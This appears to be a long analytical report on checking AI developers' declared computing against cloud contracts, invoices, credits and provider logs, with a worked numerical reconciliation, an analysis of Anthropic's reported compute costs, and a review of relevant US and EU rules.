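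In securities law, information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Anthropic evidently judged that the price of a pod, a group of chips that a supplier installs as one unit, was not material. Without that price, an examiner can't tell how much computing Anthropic's rent for leased equipment buys. The rent is about $25 billion a year, which would pay for 12.5 billion chip-hours at $2 each or 8.3 billion at $3. The difference is nearly a thousand times what 2,000 chips provide in three months, and seeing a few blacked-out prices might be enough to resolve it.

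Public statements can partly replace the redacted units of capacity tied to Amazon's investment payments. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it was using more than one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips and had secured up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity. A million chips running all year would provide 8.8 billion chip-hours, so an examiner could reject a much lower estimate of Amazon's deliveries. The 5-gigawatt figure is less useful. It comes to 1.7 gigawatts per payment if spread evenly over three payments of $5 billion, but nothing public shows that the companies set equal milestones or measured them in gigawatts.

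The contract's price list also matters because, according to the announcement, Anthropic's commitment to Amazon covers general-purpose Graviton processors as well as several generations of Trainium. Only the contract or the invoices could show how much of the $110 billion minimum goes to each.

The SEC has also not checked the figures that remain visible. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that no regulator has judged the accuracy of the prospectus. The figures are reliable mainly because investors can sue over false ones and outside auditors have examined the annual accounts.

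### Compute provisioning audits

The compute provisioning audits that Avellar and Grunewald proposed in September 2026 would have the cloud company do the accounting itself. For each customer, it would calculate

*computing supplied = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips*

If a customer ran 10,000 H100s for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 50% utilization, the provider would report 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If the provider can't measure utilization, it can assume a standard value or estimate one from the power the chips drew.

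An examiner reconciling chip-hours can leave out the first two terms, which removes the uncertainty about utilization. Ten thousand chips for 2,160 hours is 21.6 million chip-hours, however well the customer's programs ran.

The provider then adds up the chip-hours the customer's jobs used and compares the total with the chip-hours it billed. If the jobs used 17 million chip-hours and the bill covered 21.6 million, the provider would have to account for the other 4.6 million. Idle chips would be an ordinary explanation, but the gap is also slightly more than 2,000 chips could use in three months. The comparison works only if the bill includes the hours the provider gave away, listed at a price of zero.

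Providers would send their reports twice a year to accredited auditors or to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency. This schedule is slow for catching a project in progress. If a developer started a three-month training run in January, the run would end by April, but the report covering it would arrive in July at the earliest.

Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits as medium in effectiveness and relatively invasive. They acknowledge that most of their methods rely partly on trusting companies that could falsify their documents. No system for accrediting the auditors exists yet. The proposal is for export controls, under which the United States might limit how much computing a foreign cloud company could sell to customers outside the country. It would therefore not cover OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts with US providers, and an authority that wanted their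 records would need to extend it.

Heim and colleagues had already proposed in 2024 that cloud providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks do under money-laundering rules. Providers would secure their systems, keep records, verify what customers do, and sometimes cut off customers who break the rules.

They describe two ways to estimate a customer's computing. The first uses the chips the customer rented, the rental period and an assumed utilization. It relies on data that providers already keep for billing, and gives an upper limit if the assumed utilization is high enough. The second uses hardware measurements, such as counters inside the chips, traffic to their memory and electricity use. Six interviews with commercial providers suggested that many already collect this kind of data to improve their services.

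These measurements can also help identify the type of work, though less reliably. Researchers have trained software to tell AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy, but mostly on jobs they ran themselves. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

The proposal would also apply when an AI company uses its own data centers. Google doesn't invoice an outside customer when its own researchers train a model, so usage logs would be the main record of that work.

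### Ask the provider directly

Financial auditors have long had to check a company's claims against outside records. To confirm a bank balance, the auditor chooses which banks to ask, writes to them with the company's authorization and receives the replies directly, so the company can't alter them. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after its auditor could not confirm that €1.9 billion supposedly held in the Philippines existed. The two banks named in the documents said Wirecard was not their customer.

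An examiner could write to every provider in the register in the same way, and should leave the figures blank. Earlier, a dishonest developer declared 2.25 million chip-hours because that matched its cash payments. If the examiner asked the provider to confirm that the developer had paid for 2.25 million chip-hours in cash, the provider could honestly agree. The letter should instead ask the provider to fill in:

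- the chips it made available, by type, site and month, including any it supplied free
- the chip-hours it billed and the price of each type
- credits granted, spent, expired and unspent
- set-offs, true-ups and prepayments
- any side agreement that changes the price or the capacity
- any other company that owns the chips or resells them

If the developer authorizes its providers to reply, the examiner needs no legal power to get answers. If the developer refuses, the examiner knows where to look next, though the refusal doesn't prove that the developer is hiding anything.

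Auditors also search for bills that a company has left out of its accounts by checking whether payments made after the year ended were for services received before then. An examiner could find undeclared suppliers the same way, because a developer that left a cluster it used in December out of its declaration might still pay for it in February.

A normal audit does not replace these steps. Auditors check dollars and look for errors large enough to affect investors. An error of 0.5% in Anthropic's $9.86 billion of computing and infrastructure costs for the third quarter would be $49 million. An auditor might reasonably tolerate that error, but $49 million would buy about 25 million chip-hours at $2 each, more than five times what 2,000 chips provide in three months. Anthropic has also changed auditors, according to its prospectus, so an examiner interested in earlier years may need files from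 two firms.

US auditors must also examine dealings with related parties, such as large shareholders and companies under common control, because the two sides may not bargain as strangers would. They look at the business purpose of those dealings and search for related parties that the company has not disclosed. For a spending reconciliation, an examiner's list of related parties should include every supplier that holds the developer's shares or notes, guarantees its debts or resells its models. The company's own list may not be enough, since Anthropic's leaves out Google and Amazon.

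### When the provider owns part of the developer

Direct confirmation works well when the confirming party, such as a bank, has no interest in the answer, but many of the providers here do. Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*, reports that Anthropic described the loan in a filing as a source of potential conflicts of interest. Broadcom could also lose money on its support for the $63 billion vehicle if Anthropic stopped paying the rent.

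Amazon has even more at stake, because its Anthropic notes convert into shares worth $152.8 billion at the listing price. If a hidden project were discovered and Anthropic's share price fell by 10%, Amazon would lose about $15 billion on them, more than the $11 billion that Anthropic has to spend with it in an average year. When an examiner asks Amazon to confirm Anthropic's usage, some of the possible answers would therefore hurt Amazon financially.

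But a provider needs accurate bills for its own sake, because it loses revenue if it records too few chip-hours and customers complain if it records too many. Heim and colleagues point out that every provider must have internal systems to record usage accurately. The provider's auditors and tax authorities also rely on these records. To hide a cluster, employees in several departments would have to alter their records so that they still matched, and some of them might report it.

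A provider may also care less about one developer than the size of its stake suggests. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) quotes an internal document from one cloud company, which expected that if its AI partner defaulted, it could resell the computing to others or use it internally. With chips in short supply, that is probably even easier now.

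Google and Amazon sell models that compete with Claude, so they might be glad to see Anthropic caught, but also tempted to exaggerate its usage. A developer should therefore be able to see and dispute whatever a provider reports about it.

The argument about accurate bills is persuasive for hours the provider charged for, but much weaker for hours it gave away. The provider loses no revenue if a free cluster goes unrecorded, and the customer won't complain. A provider that wanted to help a developer hide a project would therefore have reason to charge nothing for it. The examiner should ask for a count of all the provider's chips, including those listed as idle or in internal use, and check it against records from a company with less at stake, such as the electricity supplier, the landlord or the chipmaker, provided that company isn't also an investor.

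People can help where documents don't exist. Baker and colleagues list finance, procurement and legal staff among the employees likely to know about undeclared computing, because such staff handle leases and bills. The SEC rewards people who report securities violations with 10–30% of the resulting penalties, and paid out about $600 million in 2023. A similar reward would be one of the few ways to find a shell company that no public filing mentions.

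If the records still disagree, Baker and colleagues suggest escalating in steps. The examiner would first ask for clarification, then investigate the particular site or contract more closely, and only then request more intrusive access, such as letting people inspect the developer's declarations directly. In an extreme case, an authority could require the developer to switch off some clusters during the investigation. A phone call is the right first step if an invoice and a log differ by only 5%.

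### The FTC's compulsory study

The FTC got its documents under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to answer questions and hand over documents even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic. It asked for every agreement behind the three partnerships among them, including term sheets, schedules and side letters. It also asked for internal documents about pricing and privileged access, and for anything the companies had given to other governments on the same subjects.

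The study found that the partnerships required the developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. Its table of figures from press reports shows that Google invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic and that Anthropic committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google. The study also found that at least one cloud company could see its partner's weekly revenue trends, so a provider may be able to help check a developer's declared customer traffic as well as its chip-hours.

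The FTC also found that some partners received much larger discounts than certain discounts the cloud companies advertised. Google publicly offered about 56% off certain GPU services to customers who committed for three years. If the list price were $4 per chip-hour, that discount would lower it to $1.76, and $1 billion would buy 568 million chip-hours instead of 250 million. An examiner who used the list price would miss more than half the computing, and could miss even more because a partner's discount could be larger.

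The study is an encouraging precedent for obtaining contracts, but much less so for obtaining data on chips, because the orders didn't ask for invoices, allocation logs or chip counts. The companies supplied information until September 2024, eight months after the orders, and the FTC published its findings in January 2025. A three-month project could have started and finished long before the last answers arrived. The public version omits the discounts, and many of its passages are blacked out because the FTC has to protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

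Commissioners who disagreed about AI policy still supported this use of the power. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson, joined by fellow Republican Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish what the documents revealed about the partnerships. He objected only to the section on possible future effects, which he called speculation from a quick and narrow study. He became the FTC's chairman a few days later. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), a review by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, still described the report's significance as uncertain under the new administration. The FTC's legal power doesn't depend on the report, however, and the agency could order companies to hand over the missing invoices and logs.

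### What current law requires

Several US or EU rules in force in December 2026 give an authority some of the records in the table, but none appears to give a single authority all of them.

**State laws** mostly concern safety practices. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer has to estimate its training computing to know whether they apply, but neither requires it to hand over the contracts and invoices behind the estimate. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, but an auditor checking a safety framework would have little reason to examine cloud bills unless the framework included a commitment about computing.

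**Federal rules** cover AI developers' finances more than their chips. Anthropic has to file quarterly accounts, and the SEC can request its unredacted exhibits, though it would do so to protect investors. Avellar and Grunewald report that US export rules did not directly regulate access to cloud computing as of July 2026. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate it where national security or foreign policy was at risk. BIS already requires inventory logs and reports twice a year from the small group of data centers approved as "validated end users" of US chips. Those reports are close to what an examiner wants, but the program is for data centers abroad.

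**The EU's AI Act** comes closest to requiring the developer declarations needed for reconciliation. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must document the computing used to train each one, the training time and the known or estimated energy use, and give this to the EU's AI Office on request. The European Commission can ask for further information to check compliance, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

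If a developer documented 5 × 10²⁵ operations for a model, that would account for about 14 million chip-hours on H100s at 50% utilization, or 0.8% of the chip-hours available in a year to a developer with 200,000 chips. The Act would not require a similar record for the remaining chip-hours, which include customer traffic, failed experiments and idle time, or for the providers that supplied the chips. A model that the developer never offered to anyone could fall outside these duties altogether.

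### Are financial records worth the trouble?

If providers' logs show chip-hours directly, it may seem pointless to start from dollars. Such logs would avoid errors like the 46% overestimate that came from using a single price for Anthropic's third quarter. Baker and colleagues argue that computing is easier to account for than other resources in AI because high-end chips are specialized and take up a lot of space. They don't include money in the comparison, but it would be harder to account for than chips because a dollar can pay for a salary or a chip and takes up no space.

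Examining financial records costs little because companies already produce them, so nobody has to install a sensor or write new software. Cape Fear Advisors found eighteen of Anthropic's computing relationships from public documents alone, and an auditor could probably read the contracts behind them in a few weeks. Some of the records also come from outsiders such as banks, which have no reason to care whether a payment went to a declared supplier. Logs exist only at providers, so the examiner has to know which providers to ask.

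Critics are right that financial records are worse than logs for measuring compute, and defenders are right that they can help identify suppliers. Once an examiner has a provider's complete and trustworthy logs, converting its bills into chip-hours only adds error. But if a developer rents 2% of its chips from a company it never mentions, even perfect logs from its other providers won't reveal them, while a bank statement might. It makes sense to use payments and contracts to find the suppliers, then get the chip-hours from their logs.

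After that, payments are still useful for checking the logs, but only for hours the developer paid for in cash. A provider's invoice and its allocation log come from the same company, so their agreement proves less than it seems to. The developer's bank record is separate evidence that the provider supplied something worth paying for. Hours bought with credits or notes, or given away free, leave no such record, so for those the examiner should spend the money saved elsewhere on a site visit and an electricity meter.

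## A complete reconciliation, worked with numbers

Suppose an examiner has obtained these records for an invented developer and wants to check one year of its computing. Provider A billed the developer $4.0 billion and accepted credits for $1.5 billion of it. Provider B's contract had a $3.0 billion minimum, but the developer used $2.4 billion of computing and paid the other $0.6 billion as a true-up. Provider C leased chips to the developer for $1.0 billion and accepted notes for the whole rent.

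All the chips are H100s, so the examiner doesn't have to convert between types. The developer declares 2.5 billion chip-hours of work.

| $ billion | Provider A | Provider B | Provider C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billed | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Paid in cash | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Settled in credits or notes | 1.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| True-up included in the bill | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
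| Bill for actual computing | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 7.4 |

### From cash to chip-hours

An examiner who has only the developer's bank statements sees $5.5 billion. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, that buys between 1.8 and 2.75 billion chip-hours. The declared 2.5 billion falls within that range, so nothing looks wrong.

The invoices show $8.0 billion, or $7.4 billion after subtracting the true-up. At the same prices, $7.4 billion buys 2.5 to 3.7 billion chip-hours. The remainder is between about zero and 1.2 billion chip-hours, so the examiner has a reason to keep looking but no evidence against the developer yet.

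The contracts then show the actual prices, which differ for reasons such as contract length. Provider A charged $2.50 per chip-hour, and the other two charged $2.00.

| Billion chip-hours | Provider A | Provider B | Provider C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| Declared | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Remainder | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The remaining 0.8 billion chip-hours equal about 91,000 chips running all year. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would draw about 128 megawatts, more than a third of what Colossus 1 uses.

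To see what each correction contributed, the examiner can apply the confirmed prices from the start:

| Step | Change in dollars | Change in chip-hours | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash only | — | — | 0 |
| Add Provider A's credits | +$1.5 billion | +0.6 billion | 0.6 billion |
| Subtract Provider B's true-up | −$0.6 billion | −0.3 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Add Provider C's notes | +$1.0 billion | +0.5 billion | 0.8 billion |

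The errors in the cash figure partly cancel. It leaves out 1.1 billion chip-hours that the developer bought with credits and notes, but it includes a true-up that would be counted as 0.3 billion chip-hours and bought none. An examiner who corrected for the credits and the true-up but missed the notes would find a remainder of 0.3 billion chip-hours, less than half the real one. An examiner who added the credits and notes but forgot the true-up would find a remainder of 1.1 billion and accuse the developer of hiding more chip-hours than it could have hidden.

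The result also depends on the prices. Here is what happens if only Provider A's price changes:

| Provider A's price | Chip-hours from A | Total delivered | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 2.0 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.2 billion |
| $2.50 (confirmed) | 1.6 billion | 3.3 billion | 0.8 billion |
| $3.00 | 1.33 billion | 3.03 billion | 0.53 billion |
| $5.00 | 0.8 billion | 2.5 billion | 0 |

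A 10-cent error in the price changes the remainder by about 60 million chip-hours, 14 times what 2,000 chips provide in three months. The remainder disappears only if Provider A charged $5.00, twice the confirmed price. That price would be strange in a long contract, but SpaceX's June terms with Anthropic imply $5.27, so the examiner can't rule it out without reading the contract. If Provider A charged $4.00 only for the hours bought with credits and $2.50 for the rest, the remainder would be 0.58 billion chip-hours.

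### What could the remainder train?

How much a remainder matters depends on the size of the project the examiner is worried about. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceX's AI division) released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. At 50% utilization, that is 139 million H100-hours. The remainder would cover nearly six such runs, or about three if utilization was only 25%.

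Grok 4 is well over a year old, and newer frontier models have probably used more training compute. A training run ten times the size of Grok 4's would take 1.4 billion H100-hours at 50% utilization. The developer couldn't fit that into the remainder unless it had also falsified some of the work it declared.

The timing of the missing hours matters. Using 0.8 billion chip-hours would take about 91,000 chips running all year, or 365,000 running for three months, and the examiner should be able to find a cluster as large as the second in the providers' logs. Hours scattered over many small sites are less worrying but still a concern. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training could let several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each carry out a large run together.

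The declared 2.5 billion chip-hours need checking too. A verifier could rerun a sample of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust and compare the results.

### Innocent causes to exclude first

The contracts can leave a large remainder even if no one is hiding anything. Suppose the examiner asks about the 0.8 billion chip-hours, gets four explanations, and confirms each one in the records.

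| Explanation | Chip-hours explained | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| In December, Provider A billed $500 million for capacity that opens in January | 200 million | 600 million |
| Provider A's bill includes $200 million for housing and powering Provider C's chips | 80 million | 520 million |
| Provider A charged $250 million for answering its own customers' requests with the developer's model, on chips that A controls | 100 million | 420 million |
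| The developer left 10% of the hours it reserved from A and C idle | 172 million | 248 million |

The first is a matter of **timing**, so the examiner moves those hours to next year's total.

The second is **duplicated capacity**. The chips are already counted in Provider C's row, so dividing the housing charge by a price per chip-hour adds 80 million chip-hours that don't exist.

In the third, the provider ran the work, so under the control rule the chip-hours belong to Provider A. The examiner should check whether the developer also declared those requests. If it did, the examiner has to subtract them from both sides, which leaves the remainder unchanged.

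Idle time is different because the developer received those hours and could have used them. The examiner should accept it only if logs or electricity readings show it. The 10% applies to the 1.72 billion chip-hours that A and C delivered after the first three corrections. Provider B billed only for use, so idle chips there cost the developer nothing extra.

That leaves 248 million chip-hours, or about 28,000 chips running all year. This is less than a third of the original remainder. It is still enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's at 50% utilization, but not quite enough at 25%.

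The examiner can also work out where these chip-hours are. About 98 million are at Provider A, and 150 million are on Provider C's chips, equivalent to roughly 17,000 of the 57,000 chips C leased to the developer. Since Provider A houses those chips, its electricity readings should show whether they were running. At full load, 17,000 chips would draw about 24 megawatts, which is much easier to find in one building than 0.8 billion chip-hours are in three companies' accounts.

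### Patterns that deserve questions

Some remainders are more suspicious than others of the same size. A suspicious remainder does not prove concealment, but the examiner should ask the developer to explain it before accepting an innocent cause.

- The declaration matches the cash. At the confirmed prices, this developer's cash would buy exactly 2.5 billion chip-hours, which is what it declared. An honest developer would have no reason to arrive at that number, because part of its cash went on a true-up and some of its computing cost no cash.
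- The missing hours follow the form of payment. The developer declared 1.0 billion chip-hours at Provider A, the same number it bought there with cash. The 0.6 billion it bought with credits are missing.
- The developer paid for capacity it didn't use while renting more elsewhere. It lost $0.6 billion at Provider B in the same year that it leased $1.0 billion of chips from Provider C. Perhaps B's capacity came in the wrong months or was too far from the developer's data. It might also have wanted chips from a supplier that keeps no record of the jobs.
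- Chips that the developer calls idle draw nearly full power. Idle chips use much less electricity than busy ones.
- The missing hours fall in one block of months, on chips with fast connections to each other. Ordinary idle time tends to come in short gaps between jobs.
- The explanation changes. A developer that first blames idle time, then a wrong price, then a duplicate invoice may just have poor records, but the examiner should get the next answer from the provider.

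### What Anthropic reports about its computing costs

Anthropic's prospectus is the best public test of how much of a real company's spending these steps can reconcile. Its 2026 figures are unaudited, but they include a total for what the company calls compute and infrastructure expense.

| | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
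| January to March 2026 | about 3.4 | 4.7 | 72 cents |
| April to June 2026 | about 5.6 | 11.6 | 48 cents |
| July to September 2026 | 9.9 | 17.0 | 58 cents |
| **Nine months** | **18.8** | **33.2** | **57 cents** |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the exact first-half total, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Subtracting Sacra's third-quarter total from its nine-month total also gives $8.945 billion.

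Revenue is a poor substitute for these figures. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025. Applying that ratio to its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 would have given an estimate of $29 billion, five times the real cost.

The split between serving customers and research matters to the examiner because a covert training run would most easily pass as research. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic's cost of serving customers was $2.4 billion, and it spent another $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development.

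Those two figures can't both be computing costs, because they add up to $12.1 billion and Anthropic reported $8.945 billion for all its computing. The $9.7 billion alone exceeds that total.

The $2.4 billion looks right, because it would leave Anthropic a margin of 85% on its $16.3 billion of revenue, the margin given in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The most likely explanation for the other figure is that $9.7 billion was Anthropic's entire research and development expense, including staff salaries and shares. If so, about $6.5 billion of it was computing and $3.2 billion was everything else.

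| First half of 2026 | $ billion | Share of computing |
|---|---|---|
| All computing and infrastructure | 8.9 | 100% |
| Serving customers | at most 2.4 | up to 27% |
| Research and everything else | at least 6.5 | at least 73% |

The split is approximate. The cost of serving customers may include things other than chips, such as support staff, so $2.4 billion is a maximum. But Anthropic might record the computing for its free users as a marketing cost, in which case some of the $6.5 billion was also spent answering their questions.

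The $2.4 billion supports the earlier conclusion that Anthropic pays for most of the chips behind its marketplace sales. If the cloud companies had paid for them, Anthropic would have spent up to 28 cents to serve each dollar of its direct sales, still more than the 13–21 cents the cloud companies keep.

An examiner who used the press figure would overstate Anthropic's first-half computing spending by $3.2 billion. At $2 per chip-hour, that is 1.6 billion chip-hours that would appear undeclared, twice the remainder in the invented example.

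### Trying the same steps on Anthropic

The examiner can start from Anthropic's reported costs instead of its cash payments. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that Anthropic has recorded the cost of cloud capacity as the capacity became available, so its reported costs should follow delivered chip-hours fairly closely.

Prices are the first serious obstacle. If the $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter cost $5.27 per chip-hour and the other $13.8 billion cost $2 to $3, Anthropic received between 5.6 and 7.9 billion chip-hours in nine months. That range is 2.3 billion chip-hours wide, nearly three times the remainder in the invented example, so an outside analyst could not have found that remainder in Anthropic's published accounts.

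Even this range may be too low. The million Trainium2 chips that Anthropic was already using in April would alone provide 4.4 billion chip-hours by the end of September. At the low end of the range, that leaves 1.2 billion, and it is hard to believe that this covers the first quarter and all the compute from Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Anthropic probably pays much less than $2 for a Trainium2-hour, as expected for a chip with about two-thirds of an H100's peak speed.

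Costs are also a misleading guide to growth in computing use. Anthropic's computing costs rose 77% between the second and third quarters. If it paid $2 for every chip-hour in the second quarter and the two prices assumed above for the third, its chip-hours rose only about 20%, from 2.8 billion to 3.4 billion. The true increase was probably larger, because the second quarter already included some of SpaceX's capacity.

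Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic expects its own dedicated infrastructure, Anthropic Direct, to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity. Its chip-hours could then grow much faster than its costs.

Anthropic Direct will also change what the reported cost contains. Strauss and O'Reilly report $161 billion of five-year equipment leases with Broadcom, which Anthropic treats more like equipment purchases than cloud bills. Forlini gives the rent as $125.2 billion, excluding interest. If the $35.8 billion difference is interest, 22% of the lease payments would ordinarily appear as a financing cost, outside Anthropic's computing expense. Dividing the computing expense by the full rental price per chip-hour would then miss 22% of the leased chip-hours. But the difference is also close to the $35 billion that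 the first special purpose vehicle borrowed, so it may be a separate lease. The examiner would need the lease schedule to tell whether it is interest or a separate lease.

The declared side of the reconciliation has almost no figures. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that the prospectus omits the capacity suppliers have delivered, the capacity in use, and the number of tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) behind Anthropic's sales. They want the SEC to ask for these figures so that investors can compare companies.

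Token counts would help an examiner reconcile spending on the computing that serves customers, which is at most 27% of the cost, but not the $6.5 billion that went mostly to research. At $2 per H100-hour, a training run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $280 million, or 4% of that $6.5 billion.
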